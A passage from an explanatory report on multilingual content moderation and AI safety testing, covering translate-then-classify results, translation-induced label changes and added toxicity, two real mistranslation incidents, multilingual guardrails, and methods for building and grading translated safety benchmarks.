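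The researchers measured each combination by its AUC (area under the curve). A classifier gives every post a toxicity score, and an operator picks a threshold above which posts count as toxic. A lower threshold catches more toxic posts but also flags more harmless ones. The curve plots the share of toxic posts caught against the share of harmless posts flagged at every threshold.

The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen toxic post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two toxic posts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless posts score 0.6 and 0.1. The toxic post scores higher in three of the four toxic-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

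The table shows the best AUC for each approach. A "matched" classifier was trained on data from the same source as the test posts, such as French comments from the same collection. An "off-the-shelf" classifier was trained on data from a different source, as is usual for an operator without its own labelled posts.

| Language | Original text, matched classifier | Original text, off-the-shelf classifier | Translate-then-classify |
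|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Malayalam | – | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Telugu | – | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Kannada | – | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Tamil | – | 0.42 | 0.44 |
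| Hebrew | – | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |

Translate-then-classify beat the off-the-shelf classifiers in 13 of 16 languages. It beat the matched classifiers in three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish) and came within 0.01 of them in three more. A matched classifier had a clear advantage only in Russian.

Four of translation's 13 wins are of no practical use because both approaches did worse than guessing in those languages: Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. Both also did worse than guessing in Hindi and Hebrew. All five Indian languages come from one dataset, and scores consistently below 0.5 can mean that the "toxic" and "harmless" labels were swapped somewhere. If so, the off-the-shelf classifier would have won the four languages credited to translation. Translation won nine of the ten languages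 where the scores beat chance, which is a stronger result than 13 of 16.

The comparison is also tilted somewhat towards translation, because the researchers picked the best combination for each language after seeing the results, and the translated route had more combinations to choose from. When they used the 102-language classifier for both routes and varied only the translator, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. GPT-4o was the best translator in nine of the 17 languages, and NLLB-200 was the best in none.

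The Amharic score of 0.99 is hard to explain because the top-scoring translations came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that did very badly at writing African languages in AfriGuard. An operator should check that the result holds on its own posts before relying on it.

### Dependence on translation quality

To see what determined the benefit of translation, the Meta researchers kept the classifiers constant. They scored the English translations with toxic-bert, an English classifier, and the originals with the 102-language classifier. The benefit was greater in languages with more web text for all four translators they compared. It also grew with translation quality, and depended more on quality with NLLB-200 than with the language models.

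The languages with the fewest classifiers also tend to have the worst translators, which is a problem for operators who screen content through translation. The researchers warn that translation could widen the gap in moderation quality between languages, even if it improves average quality.

They estimated translation quality with a version of CometKiwi, a quality-estimation tool that is less reliable for low-resource languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a Meta report on translation for 1,600 languages, compared such tools with human ratings. CometKiwi's scores had a correlation with those ratings of 0.54 for translation between high-resource languages and 0.35 for translation from low-resource into high-resource languages, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Operators should therefore not rely on a good CometKiwi score alone when deciding whether a low-resource language is ready for translate-then-classify.

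*Omnilingual MT* also found that automatic metrics often fail to detect when a translation is in the wrong language. Multiplying each score by a language detector's confidence that the text was in the right language made the metrics more accurate. A filter could use the same detector to check that its classifier is receiving English.

### Classifiers and LLM judges

The Meta researchers also used Llama 3.1 8B as an LLM judge to label posts as toxic or not. They compared accuracy this time, because the judge gave a label without a score. Averaged over all the languages, the designs had similar accuracy. The judge was more accurate on English translations than on the originals in six of the seven low-resource languages, and toxic-bert was more accurate than the judge in six of the seven.

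So a small English classifier applied to a translation can beat a much larger language model in languages the larger model handles badly. But the larger model, which served as the judge, was still a small language model from 2024. A current commercial model might reverse the result, since commercial models beat most dedicated guardrails on AfriGuard's prompts. The Urdu study described next includes three commercial models, but it measures their consistency, not their accuracy.

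### When translation changes the label

In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) gave five language models about 4,500 social-media posts in Urdu. Some were in the Urdu script, and others in Latin letters or mixed with English. Each model labelled a post as hateful, offensive or normal, translated it into English, and then labelled its own translation. The second column of the table counts every change of label. The third counts only posts that the model labelled normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English, which the study calls "missed-in-Urdu".

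| Model | Label changed | "Missed in Urdu" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The differences between the three commercial models in the share of changed labels could be due to chance. Both small open models changed significantly more labels. The figures leave out 29 posts that a model refused to translate. GPT-4o accounted for 23 of these refusals.

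A changed label does not show which label was right. Suppose a model labels an Urdu post normal and its translation offensive. The model may have failed to detect an insult in Urdu that it detected in English. Or the translator may have turned mild teasing into an insult, so the first label was correct. The decision might also have been borderline. The name "missed-in-Urdu" implies the first explanation, but no Urdu speakers checked the posts whose labels changed in the study.

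The reverse change, in which a post looks harmful in Urdu but normal in English, matters more to an operator who plans to use translate-then-classify, because the post would pass the filter. Kara-Isitt and colleagues report that such changes were more visible with the two open models, but don't give a rate. For GPT-4o, "missed-in-Urdu" accounts for only 2.4 of the 18.0 percentage points of label changes, so most of the changes were either of this reverse kind or switches between "hateful" and "offensive".

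The study's English control does not show how many label changes were random. The control posts were already in English, so the researchers set their rate of change to zero by definition. Labelling the untranslated Urdu posts twice would have shown how often each model's labels change at random.

The choice of translator affected the labels in a smaller test. Two other translators, Google Translate and a small version of NLLB-200, each translated 125 of the posts into English, and the three commercial models labelled both translations. The labels for the two translations matched 76.8% of the time with Gemini and 86.4% with Claude, and GPT-4o's rate was within that range.

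Changing the translator changed 14% to 23% of the labels. Replacing the Urdu original with Google's translation changed 12% to 15%. Replacing it with the NLLB translation changed more, 19% to 25%, probably because the quality of that translation was lower. An operator who replaces the translator should test the whole filter again, even if the classifier stays the same.

Labels changed least for posts written in Latin letters or mixed with English. This might be because such text has more in common with English, but there was only one dataset of each kind. Kara-Isitt and colleagues also cite an earlier study of three South Asian languages which found that translating into English improved classification, but another found that translation was ineffective for mixed-language posts.

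Meta's study and this one are compatible, because translate-then-classify can rank toxic posts above harmless ones more reliably on average and still give a different answer for many individual posts. Those individual answers affect whose posts are removed.

### When the translator adds abuse

A machine translator can also make harmless text look harmful by inserting an insult or obscenity, an error called added toxicity. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from Meta's SeamlessM4T translator. The English "I'm a stocky girl" became "I'm a stupid girl" in Spanish, and a man who called himself a yuppie became a stupid man in Italian. The translator seems to have replaced a rare word with a more common one.

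Such errors are infrequent. The researchers checked translations from English by a small version of NLLB-200 against lists of toxic words in each language. They found matches in 0.59% of translations of general text and 0.41% of translations of sentences describing people. But because most forum posts are harmless, even a low rate can affect many people.

Suppose the forum receives 100,000 posts a day, of which 99,000 are harmless, and the translator adds abuse to 0.5% of the harmless ones, or 495 posts. If the classifier flags 90% of those posts instead of its usual 5%, it will wrongly flag about 420 more posts every day.

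The researchers' remedy, MinTox, works in four steps:

1. Translate the sentence normally.
2. Check the translation for toxic words. If there are none, keep it.
3. If there are some, check the original. If the original is toxic too, keep the translation, because it may be faithful.
4. If only the translation is toxic, translate again and ban the words that caused the problem.

For the NLLB translator, this reduced the rate to about 0.03% on both kinds of text, with little loss of quality. It removed less from spoken translations, about a quarter to a half, because the system bans words in the text but does not control the later conversion to speech.

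Step 3 is important in moderation because banning toxic words from every translation would also remove the abuse that moderators are looking for. But the method relies on lists of toxic words in both languages, so it can miss insults that are not on the lists. It also doesn't address cases where translation makes an already toxic sentence worse, and it would probably do nothing about a false threat made of ordinary words.

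### Two false accusations

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook mistranslated his post as a threat. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic greeting that means "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English (Smith, 2017, *Israel police mistakenly arrest Palestinian man for writing ‘good morning’ on Facebook*, *Independent*).

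A police spokeswoman confirmed to the *Times of Israel* that officers had arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and released him when they found the suspicion was false. Magid (2017) reports in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Attackers had used bulldozers in the past, and the photograph seemed to fit the translated threat. Both articles draw on earlier reporting by the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*.

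The cause is uncertain. Magid notes that the colloquial Arabic phrases for "good morning to you all" and "hurt them" differ by one letter. In *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), readers of the linguistics blog Language Log suggested that the error came from confusing similar words or from using an obscure dictionary meaning, "to attack in the morning". Nobody from Facebook confirmed either explanation there.

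The second incident happened on Instagram in October 2023. A user tested a profile that contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". When viewers clicked "see translation", they read "Praise be to God, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". The user said the fault had lasted at least three hours. Instagram's owner, Meta, apologised and said it had fixed the problem, according to the BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios*. Six days later, 404 Media reported that Meta had still not explained the cause.

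In the first case, police officers read only the translation and treated it as the user's own words, as an automatic filter would, though neither report describes such a filter. An Arabic speaker could have corrected the mistake in seconds. Before a moderation system takes serious action, such as closing an account or contacting the police, someone who reads the original language should check the original text, and a second machine translation is not enough.

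### When the operator translates the policy

An operator can translate the safety policy instead of the user's text. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested whether policies for a chatbot that helps asylum seekers produce the same decisions in English and Farsi.

The researchers wrote 30 questions in English, on subjects such as border checks and sending money from Iran, and prepared human-checked Farsi versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered all 60 questions. Three guardrails then judged every answer twice, once with the English policy and once with the Farsi one. FlowJudge and Glider scored answers on five-point scales, and a difference of two or more points counted as a disagreement. The third guardrail used GPT-5-nano to give a yes-or-no verdict, and any change in its verdict counted as a disagreement.

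| Guardrail | Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers | GPT-4o's answers | Mistral Small's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5-nano (average of three runs) | 10% | 13% | 21% |
| Glider | 37% | 40% | 53% |

With Glider, translating the policy substantially changed the scores of more than a third of each model's answers. Glider and FlowJudge ran only once, so some of their disagreements may be random.

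FlowJudge was the most consistent guardrail but not necessarily the best. It gave nearly every answer a high score, up to about 1.2 points above the scores from the Farsi-speaking researcher who graded by hand. A guardrail that approves almost everything will give consistent results in any language. An operator comparing two versions of a policy should therefore include answers that break the policy and check that the guardrail rejects them under both versions.

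Glider's scores were generally closer to the researcher's with the English policy, but GPT-5-nano did worse with that policy when judging Mistral's 30 English answers. It rejected 11 under the English policy and three under the Farsi one. None would have been rejected based on the researcher's own grades.

The guardrails also produced explanations that the answers did not support. One of Glider's cited misused names that did not appear in the answer, and one of FlowJudge's described an answer as discouraging medical care when it had not. Another guardrail explanation described a user as Syrian although the question gave no nationality. Invented reasons were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi. They are a particular problem for a reviewer who cannot read Farsi, because a detailed explanation in English may seem convincing.

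The researchers suggest adding examples of safe and unsafe answers in each language to the policy and instructing the guardrail to flag uncertain judgments, but they had not yet tested either change. The helpline would need such examples anyway, since a general safety policy might allow advice that is dangerous for the helpline's users. In the asylum test, for example, telling a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy could expose them to persecution.

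### Multilingual guardrails

A multilingual guardrail can screen posts without translating them, but developers often use translation to build it. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained guardrails for 17 languages on 1.91 million examples, about three-quarters of them machine-translated from English. Each translation kept the safety label of its English original, so if translation made a harmful prompt harmless, the guardrail was trained on a wrong label.

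PolyGuard did much better than earlier guardrails. On the researchers' own test, which consists of translated English examples, the main version had F1 scores of 87.1 for detecting harmful requests and 74.1 for detecting harmful answers, compared with 68.0 and 65.7 for Llama Guard 3. On another set of prompts, PolyGuard scored 87.9 in English, 83.0 in translation and 85.1 when the text mixed languages.

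Translated tests look less trustworthy because their scores can depend on whether the training data was also translated. Kumar and colleagues trained one version only on translated examples and another only on real conversations in many languages. On their translated test, the first scored 85.0 and the second 64.7. On a collection of other multilingual tests, both scored 74.6. The first version seems to have benefited from a test that resembled its training data, an advantage it might not have with users' own messages.

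Several 2026 guardrails have improved on PolyGuard, partly by using its data. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained a much smaller model on about a million of PolyGuard's examples. It scored 83.1 for identifying harmful answers on PolyGuard's test, compared with 78.1 for the best earlier guardrail they tried. The training and test data both come from PolyGuard, so this result may also overstate how well the model would handle real messages.

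HaloGuard 2.0 checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer midway. For the helpline, this would work best if the model answered directly in the user's language. With pre-translation, the system could check the English as it appears, but it would still need to check the finished translation.

*PGuard* (2026) compared several guardrails on the PolyGuard test, and none was best on both requests and answers. PolyGuard still scored highest on requests, at 86.9, while a newer system, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored highest on answers, at 79.3.

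Scores can fall sharply on text that is not a direct translation. *SingGuard* (2026) compared guardrails on PolyGuard's prompts and on RTP-LX, which Dan and colleagues describe as a set of toxic prompts that people adapted for 28 languages. Qwen3Guard-8B, from a guardrail family that covers 119 languages, scored 84.1 on PolyGuard's prompts but 52.0 on RTP-LX. The mainly English WildGuard fell from 76.9 to 55.2. The paper's own guardrail, also called SingGuard, scored 89.4 on RTP-LX. Several of the weaker guardrails rarely raised false alarms but missed many harmful prompts in languages other than English.

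*CREST* (2025) describes a guardrail for 100 languages whose developers translated training data into only 13 of them and relied on similarities between languages for the rest. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard both depend substantially on machine-translated English data. An insult with no English equivalent is unlikely to appear in data translated from English.

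Translating only part of the training data can cause a different failure. *HaloGuard 1.0* first translated only its harmful examples, and the classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. Including both harmful and harmless examples in every language fixed this.

*BabelSafe* (2026) instead presents a safety test built from regional AI regulations in their original languages, along with BabelGuard, a guardrail that bases its decisions on policy definitions. This approach could cover rules that an English dataset lacks, but it would not by itself teach a guardrail local slang, which rarely appears in regulations.

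Most of these guardrails process only text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a multilingual system that also processes images and accepts an operator's own policy. Such a system could help when a caption that is harmless alone becomes a threat beside a particular picture. But an image can also make a false translation more believable, as the photograph did in the 2017 arrest.

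### Checking both the original and the translation

An operator can run one filter on the original post and another on its translation, and flag the post if either filter does. Suppose translate-then-classify catches 84% of harmful posts, as in the earlier calculation, and a weaker filter on the original catches 70%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 4.8% of harmful posts (16% × 30%), so together they would catch about 95%. But if each wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, together they would wrongly flag nearly 10%.

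The true gain would probably be smaller, because both filters are likely to struggle with the same slang and dialect. Because of the false alarms, the second filter should send posts to a reviewer rather than delete them automatically.

Judging by the Urdu results, reviewers who checked every post whose label changed would have to read about one in six with the commercial models, which is too many for most forums. If they checked only posts that looked normal in Urdu but harmful in English, they would read 2% to 4%. Posts that looked harmful in the original but normal in translation deserve at least as much attention, because translate-then-classify would let all of them through.

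PolyGuard's 17 languages do not include Swahili, so the forum could not use it on the original posts. The forum could instead combine translate-then-classify with a current commercial model that reads the Swahili, and send posts on which the two seriously disagree to a Swahili-speaking moderator. The moderator should see the original post before the translation, since an alarming translation could influence how they read the original.

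## Building a translated safety benchmark

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts, usually with a "harmful" or "benign" label for each prompt and a rule for grading the answers. Developers often create benchmarks in other languages by translating English ones. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, found this pattern repeatedly. The labels normally carry over unchanged, so a mistranslated prompt can make every model tested look safer than it is.

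The procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose the source items.
2. Write the translation instructions.
3. Translate.
4. Check the structure of the output.
5. Repair the failures.
6. Check whether the meaning survived.
7. Have bilingual reviewers read a sample.
8. Publish the coverage, meaning the share of intended translations that exist and passed each check.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver followed most of these steps in 11 languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Turkish and Bengali. Their paper, *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (October 2026), is a useful worked example because it reports the failures in detail.

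### Choosing items and writing instructions

The team started from seven English resources:

| Resource | Items | What the translation must preserve |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful requests | The harmful intent, at its original strength |
| JBB-Behaviors | 100 harmful and 100 benign requests | The difference between harmful and benign |
| XSTest | 250 safe questions that look dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones | The same difference, which often depends on one word |
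| WildJailbreak | 250 adversarial and benign prompts | The intent beneath any disguise |
| WildChat | 370 real conversations | Every message, in the right order |
| MATH-500 | 500 mathematics problems | Every number and condition |
| AIME 2024 | 30 competition problems | Every number and condition |

That makes 2,113 items and about 23,000 translations. Each translation kept the identifier of its English source, so anyone can compare a model's answers to the same item in two languages.

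Some items no longer test what they were written to test, even when translated well. For example, an English question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program tests whether a model overreacts to the verb. A German speaker would normally write "beenden" ("end"), so the German version wouldn't test this. A builder should replace such items before translation begins. For the helpline, suitable items would include requests for dangerous doses, along with harmless questions that sound alarming, such as what to do after an accidental overdose.

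GPT-5.4 Thinking then drafted three sets of translation instructions. One stressed the output format, one the meaning of the test item, and one natural wording. The meaning-focused set told the translator not to answer a prompt or make it safer or more harmful. Five language models tried each set on 70 items in Thai, for 1,050 attempts in all.

The team chose GPT-5-mini with the meaning-focused instructions. It produced 68 valid outputs out of 70 in the trial and was projected to cost $97 for the whole collection. With the same instructions, GPT-5.1 produced 70 valid outputs and would have cost $145. But "valid" meant only that the output had the right format, kept the numbers in mathematics problems and did not look like a refusal, so the team could not tell from the trial which instructions best preserved meaning. A Thai speaker could have read all 70 outputs from the leading candidates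 in a day or two.

### Checking structure and repairing failures

A structural check is a program that checks that each output is readable, has text in every field and, for a conversation, includes every message. In WildChat and WildJailbreak, 978 of the 6,820 intended translations (14%) failed this check and went for repair. The failure rate was 3% in the Thai trial, where only 20 of the 70 items came from these two sources. A trial should therefore include many of the longest and most harmful items, where failures are most likely.

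Dropping the failed translations would have been easier but could have biased the test. Translators are most likely to refuse the prompts that look most harmful, so omitting the refused prompts in each language makes the benchmark milder in some languages than in others.

To repair the failed items, GPT-4o translated each one again from the English, because patching the faulty translation could have left missing sentences out. The first pass fixed 392 items and left 586. Later passes reduced that number to four, three conversations in Bengali and one in Polish, but the team did not fully log those passes. Nobody can therefore say exactly how 582 of the translations were produced, so a reviewer should sample them separately. GPT-4o was also an odd choice, since some of its outputs in the Thai trial had looked like refusals. The team now favours GPT-5.1 for future repairs.

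After repair, 6,816 of the 6,820 translations existed and passed the structural check, for a coverage of 99.94%. Coverage is more informative than the pass rate among published translations, which would be 100% no matter how many failures the team had discarded.

Even so, a language detector found that 274 of the "translations" across the seven sources, or 1.2% of the audited pairs of items and languages, were still in English. They had passed the structural check because an English sentence in the right field still counts as non-empty text. XSTest, which consists of short questions, accounted for 179. If a tester left them in, part of the Turkish score would be an English score, and any gap between the two languages would look smaller than it is. Al Sahili and colleagues excluded them from their comparisons. Language detection takes little compute, so it can run as part of the structural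 check, before repairs begin.

### Two checks on meaning

The team then used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from 2025, to check meaning in two ways. In the paired check, the model received each English item with its translation and assessed whether the intent, or the mathematical content, was the same. It rated 99.6% of translations as matching.

In the blind check, the model labelled each prompt "harmful" or "benign" without seeing any other version of it. The check covered the 1,213 items from StrongREJECT, JBB-Behaviors, XSTest and WildJailbreak, in English and in all 11 languages. The translation's label matched the English label in 92.6% of cases. Of the prompts the model labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% benign after translation.

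The same model found a problem in 0.4% of translations with the paired method and in 7.4% with the other. The paired figure is probably too optimistic, because LLM judges tend to be lenient and a judge that has just read the English may interpret an ambiguous translation in the intended sense. A model under test does not have the English to help it.

The blind figure is probably too pessimistic because of judge noise, the mistakes the judge would make even with perfect translations. Gemma's labels matched the datasets' own labels on only 88.7% of the original English prompts. On the translations, its accuracy averaged 86.7%, ranging from 85.2% in Turkish to 88.4% in Spanish.

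These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement is noise. There are only two labels, so every change either makes a correct label wrong or makes a wrong label correct. Per 100 prompts:

correct to wrong + wrong to correct = 7.4 (all changes)

correct to wrong − wrong to correct = 2.0 (the fall in accuracy)

Solving the two equations gives 4.7 changes from correct to wrong and 2.7 from wrong to correct. A mistranslation would rarely correct the judge's mistake, so most of those 2.7 changes are probably noise. Noise should also cause at least as many changes from correct to wrong, since far more labels were correct to begin with. That leaves about two prompts in 100 for other causes, including mistranslation and the judge's weaker understanding of languages such as Turkish. Al Sahili and colleagues likewise treat the fall in accuracy as only a rough indication of how often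 translation changed a label.

The blind check also showed no sign that translation mainly softened the prompts. 7.4% of all labels changed, compared with 6.7% of the "harmful" ones, so the "benign" labels must have changed slightly more often than the "harmful" ones.

Labels stayed the same for 99.2% of StrongREJECT's blatant requests, but for only about 90% of the items in JBB-Behaviors and XSTest, which contain many borderline cases. A changed label on a blatant request therefore deserves immediate attention, while on a borderline item it may only mean that the judge could have chosen either label.

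The team also scored the translations automatically. They averaged 0.84 on CometKiwi, and back-translations by NLLB-200 were close to the English, with similarity scores of 0.92 to 0.95. Such scores mainly catch garbled text. The most useful result of the checks is a list of suspect translations, which the team released for others to inspect.

### Reading a sample and publishing coverage

Al Sahili and colleagues had not finished their human review when they published. They plan to have bilingual reviewers read 15 items in each language (165 in total), rate the meaning, say whether the safety-relevant or mathematical content is intact, and explain any error. The sample leaves out WildChat and WildJailbreak, the two sources with documented repairs.

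The planned sample is also small. Only ten of the 15 items in each language come from safety tests. If a reviewer found no errors in those ten, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 randomly chosen items with no errors.

A builder with a limited budget should draw two samples. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. A sample of items that the automatic checks flagged will contain more errors to fix, but including it in the estimate would make the benchmark look worse than it is.

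Reviewers also need to check whether the meaning has changed, even when the safety label still applies. For the training data of *MrGuard* (2025), a multilingual guardrail, native speakers gave a score of 0 if the safety label had changed, 1 if only the meaning had changed, and 2 if neither had. The middle score matters because a prompt about forging a prescription might become one about stealing medicine, which would still be harmful but would test something else.

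A high pass rate from human checkers is not conclusive either. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reports that XSafety, an early benchmark in ten languages, was machine-translated and then professionally proofread twice, at a cost of $3,000. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), inspectors checked a random tenth of the translations and passed more than 99% of them. But with 2,800 items in each language, the proofreading cost about 12 cents per translated item, so the proofreaders can't have spent long on each prompt. By contrast, the native speakers who later rated three of MultiJail's languages found faults in about 11% of the translations.

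Published coverage figures should show, for each language and source, how many translations the builder planned, how many failed, how many are still missing or in English, and how many a person has read. Al Sahili and colleagues give most of these figures for WildChat and WildJailbreak but have no comparable repair log for the other five sources.

### Literal translation, adaptation and native authorship

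All this assumes that the builder wants a faithful copy of the English prompt. The alternatives are to adapt the prompt to the local culture, or to have native speakers write new ones. These constructed prompts show how the choice might look for the helpline:

| Method | Test prompt in Swahili | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal translation | May I crush a Tylenol tablet into my baby's bottle? | The question is the same in every language | Few Kenyan parents would name this American brand |
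| Cultural adaptation | May I crush a Panadol tablet into my baby's bottle? | The wording is natural, and the drug is the same | Each change could make the prompt more or less harmful |
| Native authorship | A Kenyan nurse writes a question about loose tablets that a kiosk sold without a label | It covers a risk that the English set may lack | It has no English counterpart |

Literal translation is the easiest method to scale. Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, used it to build M-ALERT, which has about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages: English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Some of the language models they first tried as translators answered the prompts instead of translating them. They settled on three systems, including Google Translate, and kept the version of each prompt with the highest quality-estimation score. They dropped the 0.2%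 of prompts for which no version scored above 0.5.

Human ratings of a subset averaged 0.95 out of 1, up from 0.93 when a single system did all the translation. But the four target languages are among the easiest for machine translation. A general quality score can also be higher for a fluent translation that softens the key verb than for a more accurate one.

AI safety institutes and government offices ran into problems when they translated more than 6,000 prompts for a joint test. Vij and colleagues report that a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds innocent. The Malay team suggests agreeing on a list of sensitive verbs and nouns for every language before translation starts. The Telugu team translated some prompts from an English version of a Japanese original, so any mistake in the English carried over.

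Some of the problems came from the instructions. Translators had to leave personal names in English, which makes sense if the aim is to keep items identical. The report later lists English names among its limitations because they mix languages within a prompt and make the safety test less effective. In Farsi, which is written from right to left, this mixing can also disrupt how the text displays.

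Cantonese was harder still because machine translation kept drifting into Mandarin and simplified characters, so a native speaker had to correct it heavily. The team wrote the prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some items invalid. One prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so copying the poem was no longer illegal there. Better translation could not have fixed this item. Benchmark builders have to decide which country a test is for, as well as which language.

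Vij and colleagues conclude that prompts need to be adapted to their context, not just translated literally. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to do this systematically in *LinguaSafe*, a benchmark of 45,000 items in 12 languages that combines translated, adapted and native material. For the adapted items, Google Translate or a language model drafts a translation, a language model lists its faults, and the model then revises any draft that scores too low. People review the results.

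Reviewers must replace names, addresses, currencies and idioms with local equivalents, but keep details that the test depends on. For instance, a prompt about bias against one nationality must keep that nationality. A second reviewer checks at least 10% of the items. Safety and culture experts check a random 5% and every item whose reviewer was unsure. If the language model refuses, it must return one fixed sentence, which makes the refusal easy to detect.

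In a sample of 500 items, the share with errors fell from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay after the full process. These errors include failures to fit the local culture, so the starting rates are not comparable with MultiJail's 11%.

LinguaSafe's rules also allow an adapted prompt to become more harmful than the original, but not less. This guards against softening, the more common worry. But if the Bengali prompts are more harmful than the English ones, a model may refuse more of them for that reason alone, which could hide a weakness in Bengali. Al Sahili and colleagues' instruction to keep the severity the same is better for comparing languages.

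Native authorship avoids this problem by giving up the comparison. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that a translated benchmark inherits its English source's definition of harm, and instead defines 25 kinds of harm separately for each country, based on local institutions, online platforms and laws. *BabelSafe* takes its rules from 17 regional sources of AI regulation. Neither approach is free of outside influence. Ning and colleagues collected native posts from forums and social media, then used two existing guardrails to pick out the harmful ones, so any local insult they missed would have been left out of the benchmark.

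### The case for keeping translated items

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) favours benchmarks written natively in each language. The brief, from an industry body for leading AI developers, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It warns that translated English benchmarks contain unnatural "translationese" and drift in meaning, and that they can miss harms with no English equivalent. It advises developers not to rely solely on machine-translated benchmarks, and to report results by language and type of harm rather than as one score.

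The brief warns that a translated benchmark may be compromised if the model saw the English version during training. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge this risk for M-ALERT, whose English source had been public for more than six months. The brief also warns that dangerous prompts could leak through any translation service or reviewer that handles them. The Forum therefore recommends keeping such tests private and refreshing them regularly.

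The brief summarises emerging practice and does not test whether native prompts reveal more failures than translated ones. Native tests for weapons risks are also expensive, because each language needs people who know both the language and the science. The advice against relying solely on translation still allows translated and native prompts to be used together.

The main argument for translated items is that they allow matched comparison. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts in an English test and 80% of those in a separately written Swahili test. The model may be less safe in Swahili, or the Swahili prompts may be harder to recognise as harmful. If the prompts are sound translations of each other, the second explanation is much less likely. Al Sahili and colleagues kept the source identifiers for this reason and used them to compare refusals by two small models.

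Matched items can also reveal differences between languages that average scores and separate native tests cannot. On M-ALERT, the open model QwQ-32B gave safe answers to 97% to 98% of prompts in each of the five languages, but it received the same verdict in all five on only 89.4% of prompts. That is about what one would expect if its failures in each language fell on different prompts.

Language may not have caused the failures. Friedrich and colleagues generated the responses with some randomness in word choice, so two English runs might also have failed on different prompts. Running the English test twice would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

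Small differences in translation can also matter. In one example from Friedrich and colleagues, Llama 3.1 answered an English request for a "fake news article" about Donald Trump with a joke about burgers, but refused the German version. They consider the translation accurate, but its phrase "gefälschten Artikel" drops the word "news" and sounds closer to a forged article than to a spoof. The model may have been responding to that difference.

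The best test for the helpline would have two parts. A few hundred carefully checked translations would show whether the model is less safe in Swahili than in English. Kenyan nurses and parents would write a second set of test items covering local medicines, dialect words and the mixture of Swahili and English that people use in texts. The helpline should report the two scores separately.

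## Grading answers across languages

After a model answers a set of Swahili test prompts, a person or a program has to decide which answers are refusals and which are harmful. Mistakes at this stage distort the refusal and harmful-answer rates even if every prompt was translated perfectly.

### Who reads the answer, and in which language

Suppose a parent asks the helpline about adult tablets. The model replies in Swahili that it cannot recommend a dose for a child, then adds that many parents give half a tablet. In this constructed example the answer is harmful, but each kind of grader could miss that for a different reason:

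| Grader | How it could miss the harm | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | A reader without medical training may not know that half a tablet is too much | Slow and expensive; readers disagree about borderline answers |
| LLM judge reading the Swahili | It may recognise the refusal and misread the sentence after it | Testers often don't know how well it reads the language |
| LLM judge reading an English translation | The translator may drop "half a tablet" | Garbled Swahili can become fluent English, and an answer in the wrong language looks normal |

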